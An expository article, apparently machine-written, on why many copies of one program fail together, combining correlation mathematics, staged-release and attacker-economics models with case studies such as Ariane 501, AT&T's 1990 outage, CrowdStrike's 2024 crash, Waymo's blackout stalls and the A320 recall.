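# Correlated failure when one program is copied across many deployments

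## Background: design cost, copies and shared failure

Correlated failure in copied software is the tendency of many installations of one program to fail together because they share the same flaws. Writing, training and testing a program may cost millions, while another copy costs almost nothing, so whoever has paid for a good program has good reason to run it wherever it is useful. A hospital or vehicle fleet that receives a copy gets a better program than it could have afforded alone, but it also gets any mistakes the designers left in, as does every other user. Reliability engineers, statisticians and nuclear regulators have each worked out parts of the mathematics of shared failure, mostly while studying problems other than copied software. Their results show how copying changes the spread of losses without changing the average loss.

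### The best program for a given machine

Classical decision theory defines a perfectly rational agent as one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Outside trivial settings, no computer can do this, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed judging whole programs instead of single actions. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better on average.

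The formal definition needs a machine M, the set of programs that M can run, a set **E** of environments with a probability P(E) for each, and a utility function with which the designer scores everything that happens. A program l has a value V(l, M, E) in each environment, namely the utility of the history it produces there. Its overall value is the weighted average

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ P(E) · V(l, M, E),

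and the bounded-optimal program is the l that makes this sum largest.

Chess shows how large the search for the best program can be. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess. At least one has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules, but Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot identify it. They could solve a smaller problem, a simulated mail sorter that reads zip codes while the next letter may arrive at any moment. The designer chooses which neural networks to run on each letter, and in what order. At the most favorable arrival rate, the optimal sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

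The definition concerns one agent on one machine. It has no term for the effort of finding the program or the number of other machines that will run it.

### Spreading the cost of the search

The best program may not be worth the resources needed to find it. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, drew this distinction for a related problem, choosing the reward signal that guides a learning agent with limited computing power. Weak mitigation means that some reward signal exists that would make the agent perform better. Strong mitigation requires that the agent still come out ahead after using part of its own limited computation to find that signal. Bratman and colleagues consider strong mitigation much more consequential in practice, but they note in a footnote that weak mitigation may also be worthwhile if the reward function is used long enough to make up for the computation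 spent finding it.

Copying is extended use across many places at once. Let C be the design cost, N the number of deployments (the places where the program runs and makes decisions), and v the average value that a copy produces in one deployment, after running costs. Then

value per deployment = v − C/N.

Suppose a program costs $5 million to design and each copy yields v = $8,000. With a single deployment, the program loses $4,992,000. It breaks even at 625 deployments. The net gain per deployment is $3,000 at 1,000 deployments and $7,950 at 100,000, which is nearly all of v.

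By the same formula, it is worth spending more on design as N grows. An extra $2 million of testing that raises v by $1,000 pays for itself once there are more than 2,000 deployments. This is a serious advantage of copying, because the developer of a widely used program can afford testing that no single user would buy, and the program may well fail less often as a result.

A second program adds more to the cost of each deployment when there are few deployments. If two separately designed programs each cost $5 million and each serve half of 1,000 deployments, the design cost per deployment doubles from $5,000 to $10,000, and the $3,000 gain becomes a $2,000 loss. With 100,000 deployments, the second program adds only $50 per deployment. The saving from using a single program therefore matters most for small populations and is close to trivial for very large ones, which have the most to lose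 at once from a shared failure.

If each failure costs a fixed amount, v already includes that amount times the chance of failure, so v − C/N is the same whether the copies fail one at a time or all at once.

### Versions, copies, faults and failures

A version is a program that someone designed separately from the other programs for the same task. Copies are instances of exactly the same program, each running in its own deployment. A version may have one copy or a million. A patched release that keeps nearly all of its predecessor's code is hardly a separate version in this sense, even if it has a new version number.

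Engineers mostly describe what goes wrong inside a program using the terms that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) defined in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input, which Avižienis and colleagues call the activation pattern, makes it active. Here, "trigger" means that input, or a date, a load or any other event with the same effect. The fault is in the program from the day someone writes it, but the failure happens in a particular deployment on a particular day.

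Copies of a program can share a fault and still fail on different days. For example, if a program that schedules drug doses in many hospitals mishandles 29 February, all the copies fail on that day. If it mishandles patients who weigh more than 200 kilograms, each copy fails only when its hospital treats such a patient, which will happen at different times and may never happen at some hospitals.

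The same input does not always make every copy fail. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce its activation and elusive if they cannot do so systematically. Most of the design faults that remain in large software are elusive, they write, because activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Two copies with different histories can therefore give different results for the same request. Two identical channels protect against physical breakdown, assuming that hardware components fail independently. They can also cope with elusive design faults if the system rolls back to an earlier state and tries again. An identical spare does not help against a solid design fault, because it reproduces the failure.

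### How correlation changes the spread

The running example has 1,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance of failing during some fixed period. All figures in the example are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic.

If N deployments each fail with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np, which here is 10. Expected values add up whether or not the events are independent, so this holds for both 1,000 unrelated programs and 1,000 copies of one program.

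The spread is another matter. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two deployments:

r = (probability that both fail − p²) / p(1 − p).

At r = 0 the failure of one deployment is no guide to the other. At r = 1 they always fail together or not at all. The variance of the total, the usual measure of spread, is the sum of N individual variances of p(1 − p) each, plus a covariance of r·p(1 − p) for every ordered pair of different deployments, of which there are N(N − 1). Collecting terms gives

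variance = Np(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)r].

*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) states the same result in slightly different notation. Survey statisticians have long called the factor in square brackets the "design effect". They use it because people from one household or village tend to give similar answers, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand strangers.

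A related quantity makes the loss of independence easier to picture. With n independent deployments, the share that fails has variance p(1 − p)/n. Setting this equal to the variance of the share among N correlated deployments and solving for n gives the effective number of independent deployments:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

For N = 1,000 and p = 0.01 the formulas give:

| Correlation r | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Effective number |
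|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 is negligible between two deployments, but among a thousand it more than triples the standard deviation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of deployments. Adding more deployments does little to reduce the relative spread, because the effective number of independent deployments approaches a limit of 1/r as N grows. At r = 0.1, a population of ten thousand or ten million has the same relative spread as about ten independent deployments.

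The correlation r between deployments' failures can be negative, meaning that one failure makes another less likely, but only slightly negative when there are many deployments. The appendix to *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) rescales m equally correlated variables so that each has variance 1. Their sum then has variance m + m(m − 1)r. Variance cannot be negative, so r must be at least −1/(m − 1), which is about −0.001 for a thousand deployments, while it can be as high as 1.

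### One draw from an uncertain design

The 29 February fault causes correlated failures because every copy encounters the trigger on the same day. Failures can also be correlated without a shared trigger date, even if the copies run in different countries and never receive the same input.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models both the development and the use of a program as random. Development draws one program from all those that a given development method might have produced. Use draws one demand from all those that users might make, with probabilities that may differ between user environments. When an organisation copies its program to N deployments, the program is drawn only once, while the demand is drawn N times.

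Write q for the share of demands on which the finished program fails. Before release the designers do not know q. They have at best a range of possible values with a probability for each, and the average of that range is p. Given q, and given unrelated inputs, the deployments fail independently of one another. But q is the same for all of them. The chance that two particular deployments both fail is the average of q², which exceeds p² by exactly the variance of q, and therefore

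r = variance of q / p(1 − p).

This is zero only if the designers are certain of q, and it can never be negative.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the program contains a fault that makes it fail on 10% of inputs, and a 90% chance that it never fails. Each deployment still has a 1% chance of failure, and the expected number of failures among 1,000 is still 10. But 10 failures almost never occur, because there is a 90% chance that nothing fails and a 10% chance that about 100 deployments fail, give or take 20. The variance of q is 0.0009, so r is about 0.09, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 30, and the 1,000 deployments amount to roughly 11 independent ones.

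Hisakado and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that shows how general this way of producing correlation is. If the members of a population are interchangeable and the population could in principle grow without limit, any pattern of dependence among them is equivalent to drawing an unknown probability once and then running independent trials with that probability. Biologists had used such a model for the number of affected fetuses in litters of laboratory animals, where simpler one-parameter models fitted the data badly.

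The correlation comes from the designers' uncertainty about whether the program contains the fault. Whether or not it does, the individual failures are independent. Testing can reduce this uncertainty. Twenty clean trial runs on independently chosen inputs would cut the chance of the fault from 10% to about 1.3%, and the expected number of failures from 10 to about 1.3. The correlation would stay close to 0.1, because a fault that the trials missed would still cause about a hundred deployments to fail. But an organisation has to decide, before it knows q, whether to copy the program, and without such trials it faces a 10% chance that about a hundred deployments will fail.

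Nuclear safety analysts face the same issue with valves and pumps, and they treat it as a problem of calculating risk correctly. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls it the state-of-knowledge correlation. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure chances of single components into the risk of an accident.) Analysts usually estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same pooled data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is also too low for a similar one. In the report's worked example, a system has two parallel valves and fails only if both fail to open. Each valve has an average failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000. Multiplying the two averages gives about 2.3 in a million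 for the pair. Carrying the shared uncertainty through the calculation gives the correct figure of 6 in a million, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by a factor of about 2.7.

Drouin and colleagues warn against confusing this with common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several components. Allowing for one does not account for the other, so a sound model includes both. In software, common-cause failure corresponds to a trigger that reaches many copies at once, and shared ignorance to a fault whose extent nobody knew. The argument from shared ignorance is, if anything, stronger for programs than for valves, because copies of a program have the same code, while valves of one make can still differ in their castings and wear.

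The valve example also shows that correlation can raise the average loss even though it doesn't change the average number of failures. Correlation makes two given components more likely to fail together, so the average loss rises wherever the harm comes from joint failure. In the running example, the chance that two particular deployments both fail is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, and 1 in 1,000 with the 10% chance of a fault. If the total loss grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures (a convex loss), this difference raises the expected loss.

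The quality of a learned program depends partly on chance, and every copy shares the result. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program assembled from learned decision rules comes within a small margin of the bounded-optimal one with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ′). Here m is the number of rules in the optimal program, δ is the allowed chance that learning a rule goes wrong, and δ′ is the allowed chance of misjudging how good the rule is. With three rules and both δ and δ′ set to 1%, the guarantee leaves up to a 6% chance of a worse program. The designer can reduce that chance by using more training examples, which means a larger C. If the chance were the full 6%, a thousand separately trained programs would include about sixty poor ones on average, while a thousand copies of one program would have a 6% chance of all being poor.

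### What a single correlation figure leaves open

The failure probability p and the correlation r between deployments do not determine how many deployments will fail on a bad day. A program with a 10% chance of a fault that hits 10% of inputs has p = 0.01 and r of about 0.09. Another program could have the same p, r and standard deviation if it normally failed on about 0.9% of inputs, independently from place to place, but had a chance of roughly 1 in 1,090 of failing everywhere at once. Across a thousand deployments, the first program would cause about a hundred failures one time in ten and would practically never bring down all thousand. The second would usually cause about nine failures but would, very rarely, bring down all thousand, so a hospital network would prepare quite differently for the two.

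Credit analysts face this problem with borrowers who may default together. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, worked out every possible distribution of defaults among interchangeable borrowers with a given default probability and correlation. For 100 borrowers with a default probability of 1.7% and a correlation of 1/6, the 99% quantile, which total defaults exceed at most 1% of the time, can lie anywhere from 2 to 55. A standard model in which the shared default probability follows a beta distribution puts it at 29. An analyst can't tell from the default probability and correlation alone which value is right, and data on joint defaults are scarce.

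A 99% quantile can fall as correlation rises, even when the portfolio has not become safer. In their figures for the 1.7% portfolio, the beta model's 99% quantile rises from 29 to 57 to 94 defaults as the correlation goes from 1/6 to 1/2 to 5/6. In a safer portfolio, with a default probability of 0.3%, it falls from 9 to 4 to 0, because the losses become concentrated in events with a probability below 1%, which the quantile does not register. In the running example, the 99% quantile likewise falls from 18 failures with independent deployments to zero with r = 1, because all 1,000 deployments then fail together with a probability of exactly 1%.

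## How copied programs fail by accident, and how repair spreads

A correlation coefficient measures how strongly copies tend to fail together, but not the mechanism, which determines how many copies fail and what could have stopped the failures. Copies can hit the same fault because they receive the same input. One failing copy can send messages that bring down its neighbors. An operator can send a bad update to every machine at once. Copies that all work as designed can still halt if they need help from the same few people in the same hour.

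### The same fault meets the same input

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and movement. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software. One supplied the guidance data while the other ran alongside, ready to take over.

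Both units were still running an alignment routine that had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had kept it for commonality with the older Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from floating point to an integer. When the number grew too large to convert, the software raised an error, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds into the sequence. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason and sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

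The designers had identified seven variables whose conversion might cause such an error. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed that the other three could not grow too large. That was true on Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity builds up five times faster on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

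Shutting a unit down after an error makes sense if errors come from random hardware breakdowns, because the spare is then probably healthy. On flight 501, this rule shut down what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The second unit gave no protection because a design fault that recurs reliably under the same conditions also occurs in an identical spare. Although only two copies failed, the whole rocket depended on them.

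### A failure that spreads between copies

On 15 January 1990, one failure led to the next in AT&T's long-distance telephone network, unlike in the Ariane case, where neither unit caused the other to fail. AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 of its main long-distance switches in mid-December. Larry Seese, its director of technology development, described the fault to the magazine *Telephony*, and Neumann (1990) circulated the account in *Cause of AT&T network failure*.

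A switch in New York had an equipment problem, stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and signaled the other switches to hold their traffic. The old software would then have sent a message that the switch was back, but the new software started sending calls again without one, and a neighboring switch treated the first call message as the notice. If a second call message arrived during the moment the neighbor took to update its records, the neighbor's software tried to execute a meaningless instruction, and that switch shut itself down. After resetting, it also started sending calls, which could knock out other switches in the same way.

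According to BTW Media, which summarizes AT&T's technical statement, the two messages had to arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other. Every switch had a duplicate processor for this work, but the duplicate ran the same code, so another pair of messages could disable it too.

In a simple model, whether such a chain dies out depends on R, the average number of other switches that each restarting switch causes to restart. If R is less than 1, the expected number of restarts, counting the first, is 1/(1 − R), which is two for R = 0.5 and ten for R = 0.9. If R is greater than 1, the chain can go on indefinitely, because a switch that has recovered can fail again. R depends on how many neighbors run the faulty code and how closely call messages follow one another. AT&T's engineers stabilized the network by reducing the message traffic between switches, before they found the root cause.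 The network was back to normal by 11:30 p.m., about nine hours after the trouble began.

For much of that time, about half of all long-distance calls failed to connect, according to *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990). AT&T's own figures are in a question-and-answer sheet that survives in an online digest, alongside letters from Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990). The network completed 83 million of 148 million call attempts that day, compared with 80 to 85 million of 110 million on a typical business day. Completed calls were therefore about normal for the whole day, but uncompleted attempts rose to 65 million from the usual 25 to 30 million. Some of the increase must have been people redialing, so fewer calls were probably lost for good than these figures suggest.

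### One faulty update for every machine

The computers that crashed on 19 July 2024 had all received the same faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike; no message passed between them. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows machines for signs of attack, regularly receives small files describing new threats. The company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the file at 05:27, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

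The fault that crashed machines on 19 July had been in the sensor since February, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A new version released that month introduced a template with 21 fields, but the code that filled it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every file had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The file of 19 July required a specific match in that field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and the whole machine crashed because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system. Testing had missed the fault because all 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard in the 21st field, and the program that checked new files was written as if the sensor would receive 21 values.

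Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected machines that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had. The sensor's driver loads early in startup so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. An affected machine could therefore crash at every restart before it had downloaded the corrected file, and people had to repair many machines by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes (an assumed figure), eight million machines would need two million hours of work, or about a thousand working years. On 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before it, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

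Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. An organization with a mixture of operating systems therefore still had some working machines, even if all its machines ran CrowdStrike's software. The loss depended on how many Windows machines received the file in those 78 minutes and how long each waited for repair.

### Sound copies that need the same help

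Waymo's driverless cars seem to have had no comparable fault when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the procedure had worked in smaller outages.

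Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

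KQED also reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. That many can be enough on an ordinary day but far too few in a blackout. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten operators and each request takes two minutes, so the operators can answer 300 an hour. If a car normally needs help once in ten hours of driving, they receive 100 requests an hour and are idle two-thirds of the time. Now suppose a blackout raises this to one request per hour of driving without damaging any car. The operators can still answer only 300 an hour, so in the long run about 300 cars are moving at any moment and 700 are waiting, for more than two hours each.

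The jam then affected another shared resource, Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also had records of at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved a car themselves, while Waymo knew of only two.

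Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is fair for any single car, but every copy of the program follows the same rule to stop and wait for an answer, so a program that is safe in one car can still jam a city when hundreds of cars run it. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. Using several different driving programs would not have prevented the backlog if they had all relied on the same operators.

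### One repair for every copy

A shared program also has shared repairs. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per copy per day, and the copies meet its trigger at unrelated times. N copies together produce λN failures a day, so the first comes after 1/(λN) days on average. With λ = 0.001, a single copy would run for nearly three years before the fault showed. Among 1,000 copies it would show after about a day. If engineers then need τ days to correct the fault everywhere, the expected number of failures is

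1 + λNτ,

which is 11 for a repair time of ten days.

If the 1,000 programs were instead written separately, each with its own fault and the same λ, a failure in one would lead to a repair only in that one. If they stayed in use long enough, nearly every fault would cause a failure, so there would be about 1,000 failures, each needing a different repair. Copying reduces the number of failures by a factor of about 90 if users notice and report the first one, the developer can work out the cause, and the repair is correct.

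Airbus's recall of its A320 family of jets in November 2025 illustrates this advantage. On 30 October (Tom's Hardware, *Data corruption hobbles Airbus fleet, firm orders immediate software fix*), a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed engaged and the loss of altitude was brief and limited, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026). Even so, there were 15 reported injuries and the flight diverted to Tampa (Clyde & Co, *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption*, 2025). On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and called for immediate action across the fleet.

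The fault was in a computer that controls pitch and roll, and it affected about 6,000 aircraft. European regulators gave airlines until the first flight on 30 November to install a serviceable computer, and grounded any aircraft that missed the deadline, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). On 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) said fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the repair. One incident had thus led airlines to fix nearly 6,000 aircraft, most of them over a single weekend. The investigation took longer than the repair, with 29 days passing between the incident and the recall. If all 6,000 aircraft were in service during that time, they spent about 174,000 aircraft-days with the fault.

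The repair was cheap for most aircraft. About two-thirds needed only a return to the previous software version, industry sources said in ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*. For the 2,007 affected aircraft registered in the United States, the FAA estimated three hours of work each at $85 an hour, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airbus Autopilot Fix After Mystery Altitude Dips*. That is $255 per aircraft and about $512,000 in all, excluding replacement parts and lost flights. JetBlue alone cancelled about 20 flights, according to American Machinist's *Airbus Recalls 6,000 A320 Jets* (2025). The airlines' total cost must have been well above the labor bill, but it is unclear by how much. Repairing a whole fleet at once also takes many aircraft out of service together. Over half of the world's A320s needed technicians within the same few days.

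### What a trial release can find

A developer can get much of the benefit of many copies without exposing them all to a new version at once. In a staged release, a small group of copies runs the new version first, and the rest receive it only if nothing goes wrong. After the July crash, CrowdStrike began releasing its threat files this way, sending each file to successively larger groups and waiting after each step.

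The chance that a trial finds a fault follows from the rate λ. Let m copies run the new version for T days. In a very short time Δ, one copy avoids the trigger with probability 1 − λΔ. Over T days there are T/Δ such intervals, so the copy avoids the trigger throughout with probability (1 − λΔ) to the power T/Δ, which approaches exp(−λT) as Δ shrinks. If the copies meet the trigger independently, the chance that all m avoid it is exp(−λT) multiplied by itself m times, or exp(−λmT). The trial therefore finds the fault with probability

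1 − exp(−λmT).

For a ten-day trial this gives:

| Rate λ per copy per day | m = 100 | m = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 39% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Only the product of m (copies) and T (days) matters, so 500 copies run for ten days are as good as 100 copies run for 50. For a 95% chance of finding a fault that causes λ failures per copy per day, a developer needs about 3/λ copy-days, which is 3,000 for a λ of 0.001 and three million for a λ of one in a million. Almost any trial will miss the rarer fault, which will still cause about ten failures a day once there are ten million copies.

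The larger a clean trial is, the safer it is to release the remaining copies. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the program contained a fault with λ = 0.001, ten clean days with 100 copies reduce that chance to about 4%, and ten clean days with 500 copies reduce it to less than 0.1%.

Staging prevents relatively few failures when a fault takes a long time to appear. With λ = 0.001, releasing to all 1,000 copies reveals the fault after one day on average and releasing to 100 reveals it after ten, with one failure in each case. Staging prevents failures while engineers work on the repair, since over another ten days the full release would produce about ten more failures and the trial group about one.

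Staging a release prevents far more crashes when a fault appears quickly. After the bad file arrived, CrowdStrike's sensor crashed a machine at the operating system's next routine notification. If that notification took an hour to come on average, a one-hour trial on ten machines would have had a more than 99.99% chance of catching the fault. Even if the file had been withdrawn no sooner than it was, releasing it to only 1% of the machines would have crashed about 80,000 devices instead of more than eight million.

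### Triggers that a trial misses

The formula fails when copies do not meet the trigger independently. Suppose the trigger is an event that reaches every copy at the same moment, and such events occur at random with rate κ per day. The chance that at least one occurs during a trial of T days, and so reveals the fault, is 1 − exp(−κT), however many copies take part.

The drug-scheduling program that mishandles 29 February shows how large the error can be. The date comes once every 1,461 days in the usual four-year cycle, so a ten-day trial that starts on a random day has about a 0.7% chance of including it. A developer who treated 1/1,461 as an ordinary λ and ran 500 copies would calculate a 97% chance of seeing the failure. Adding copies would raise the calculated figure but not the real chance. The developer could test the date directly by setting the clock forward on a single machine.

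A long service record does not help if conditions have since changed. Ariane 4 flew with the same type of inertial unit, but its trajectory could not produce the velocity that set off the fault, so its clean record did not show that the unit would work on the faster Ariane 5. CrowdStrike's sensor had also run for months before a file used the 21st field. That file went to every customer in July without its own staged rollout. A company that stages new versions of a program, but not the data files that change how it behaves, can still crash every copy at once. Attackers can also defeat a trial by waiting until the release is complete.

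Some failures can't occur in a small trial. Fifty Waymo cars in a blackout would hardly have overwhelmed a staff of operators sized for thousands of cars. If only 5% of the switches in AT&T's network had run the new software, a restarting switch would have had about a twentieth as many vulnerable neighbors. Even an R of 10 in the full network would have fallen to 0.5, and a chain would have ended after about two restarts on average. An engineer who investigated one odd restart might have found the fault, but no one would have seen the network collapse.

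AT&T in effect ran a long trial, since the new software was on all 114 switches for about a month before the outage, or roughly 3,400 switch-days. By the formula, a fault with λ = 0.001 would have had a 97% chance of appearing in that time. The actual fault required a restart and two closely spaced calls at the same switch, and it caused a national outage only because the restarts kept triggering one another.

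### How long a repair should wait

A repair also reaches every copy, and it may contain a fault of its own. For example, CrowdStrike's faulty file was meant to improve protection. Testing a repair before releasing it can catch such faults, but it leaves the old fault in place for longer.

If 1,000 copies share a known fault and each fails at a rate of λ = 0.001 per day, about one copy fails each day. Testing the repair on 100 copies for ten days allows about nine failures among the 900 unrepaired copies. Testing it on ten copies for one hour allows about 0.04. If there is a 1% chance that the repair brings down every copy that receives it within an hour, sending it to all 1,000 immediately causes ten failures on average. The one-hour trial reduces this to 0.1, plus the 0.04 from the delay.

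An hour's trial is therefore worthwhile in almost any case where the copies can keep running during it. The ten-day trial makes sense only if subtle new faults are likely, or if they would do much more harm than the old one. Reverting to an earlier version needs less testing than installing new code, because the earlier version already has a record in service. AT&T reverted to its previous program the day after its outage. An A320 operator could likewise install the earlier software within a day or two with some confidence, but only because it was still available and compatible with most of the fleet.

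## How attackers profit from identical software

The crashes of AT&T's switches and CrowdStrike's customers' computers were accidents, and the number of copies determined how much damage the faults could do. More copies also give attackers a stronger reason to look for faults. Security specialists have argued over this since 2003, at first mostly about Microsoft Windows.

### The case against a Windows monoculture

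*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against running one operating system almost everywhere. At the time, Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. The seven specialists published their report through a trade association that had long criticized Microsoft. Daniel Geer, the lead author, was out of a job the day after it appeared, according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*. His employer, the security firm @Stake, did business with Microsoft.

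Power, food distribution, air traffic control and banking all rely on networked computers. An attacker who takes over other people's machines gains their computing power without paying for it. Geer and colleagues thought that only two kinds of attack could threaten a whole society. One is an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, which a government can protect with enough money and skill. The other is a cascade, in which each captured machine goes on to attack others. Most new machines belonged to ordinary users with no training in security, so nobody could guard them one by one.

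Cascades happen most easily when machines are alike. According to the report, the Nimda and Slammer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread quickly because they had to guess very little about the computers they reached. Nimda could get in through any of five vulnerabilities. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, which left users who had not installed the patch exposed. Spare machines don't help if the same attack works on them too. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mixture of systems would limit the damage, and that users would not create one themselves because their programs and documents tied them to Windows.

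They therefore wanted governments to limit any one operating system to 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted governments to require Microsoft to publish the specifications that other companies needed to build compatible products, and to offer its Office programs on rival systems. They thought splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would achieve little, since it would replace one monopoly with two.

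The worms are good evidence that a uniform network lets an attack spread, but they are weaker evidence for the 50% limit. For a worm that picks targets at random, halving the share of vulnerable machines roughly halves R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects. That would stop a worm with an R of 1.5, but a worm with an R of 20 would still have an R of 10, enough to reach nearly every vulnerable machine. The limit would still help by keeping the other half of the machines working, as long as the worm carried no exploit for the second system, but a worm can carry several exploits, and Nimda carried five for one system.

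*CyberInsecurity* also estimates that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. This figure was calculated without a count of actual flaws, from an estimate that Windows had four to six times as much code and an assumption that flaws increase with the square of code size. It concerns the quality of Microsoft's software rather than uniformity, and Geer told InternetNews that a monoculture made up entirely of Linux "would be just as bad".

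### When an attack pays

Finding a flaw and turning it into an exploit, a working method of attack, takes skilled labor. The attacker pays for that labor once and can then use the exploit on every copy. Let c be the cost of the exploit, s the share of copies on which it succeeds, and g the average gain from each success. With N copies in use, the attacker expects

profit = sgN − c,

so the attack pays once

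N > c/(sg).

If c is $1,000,000, s is 0.1 and g is $100, each copy is worth $10 to the attacker on average, and the threshold is 100,000 copies. The attacker would lose $990,000 by attacking the 1,000 deployments of the running example, but would make $9 million by attacking a million copies. The program's designer gains from scale in the same way.

If each of N copies fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np. Copying does not change p when failures are accidental, but p depends on N when attackers are involved. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing by accident in some period. Suppose also that, once the program is popular enough for attacks to be profitable, there is a 20% chance that someone mounts one during that period and breaks into 10% of the copies. The risk of attack adds 2 percentage points to each copy's chance of failure. The expected number of failures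 per thousand copies therefore rises from 10 to about 30 even though the code has not changed, and the extra failures all come at once.

Using several versions can keep the number of deployments running each one below the threshold at which an attack is profitable. If 150,000 deployments run one version, the attacker expects to take $1.5 million, a profit of $500,000 after the $1 million cost of the exploit. If two versions serve 75,000 deployments each, and an exploit for one is useless against the other, each exploit brings in $750,000 and neither is worth writing. With a million deployments, two versions are not enough to deter the attacker, because each exploit still brings in $5 million. It would take ten versions to reduce the profit to zero.

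If each version costs $5 million to design, one version costs $5 for each of the million deployments, and ten versions cost $50. If using ten versions removes the 2% chance of a successful attack, the extra $45 is worth paying when an attack costs its victim more than $2,250. This leaves out the cost of running and supporting ten programs, which may be much larger.

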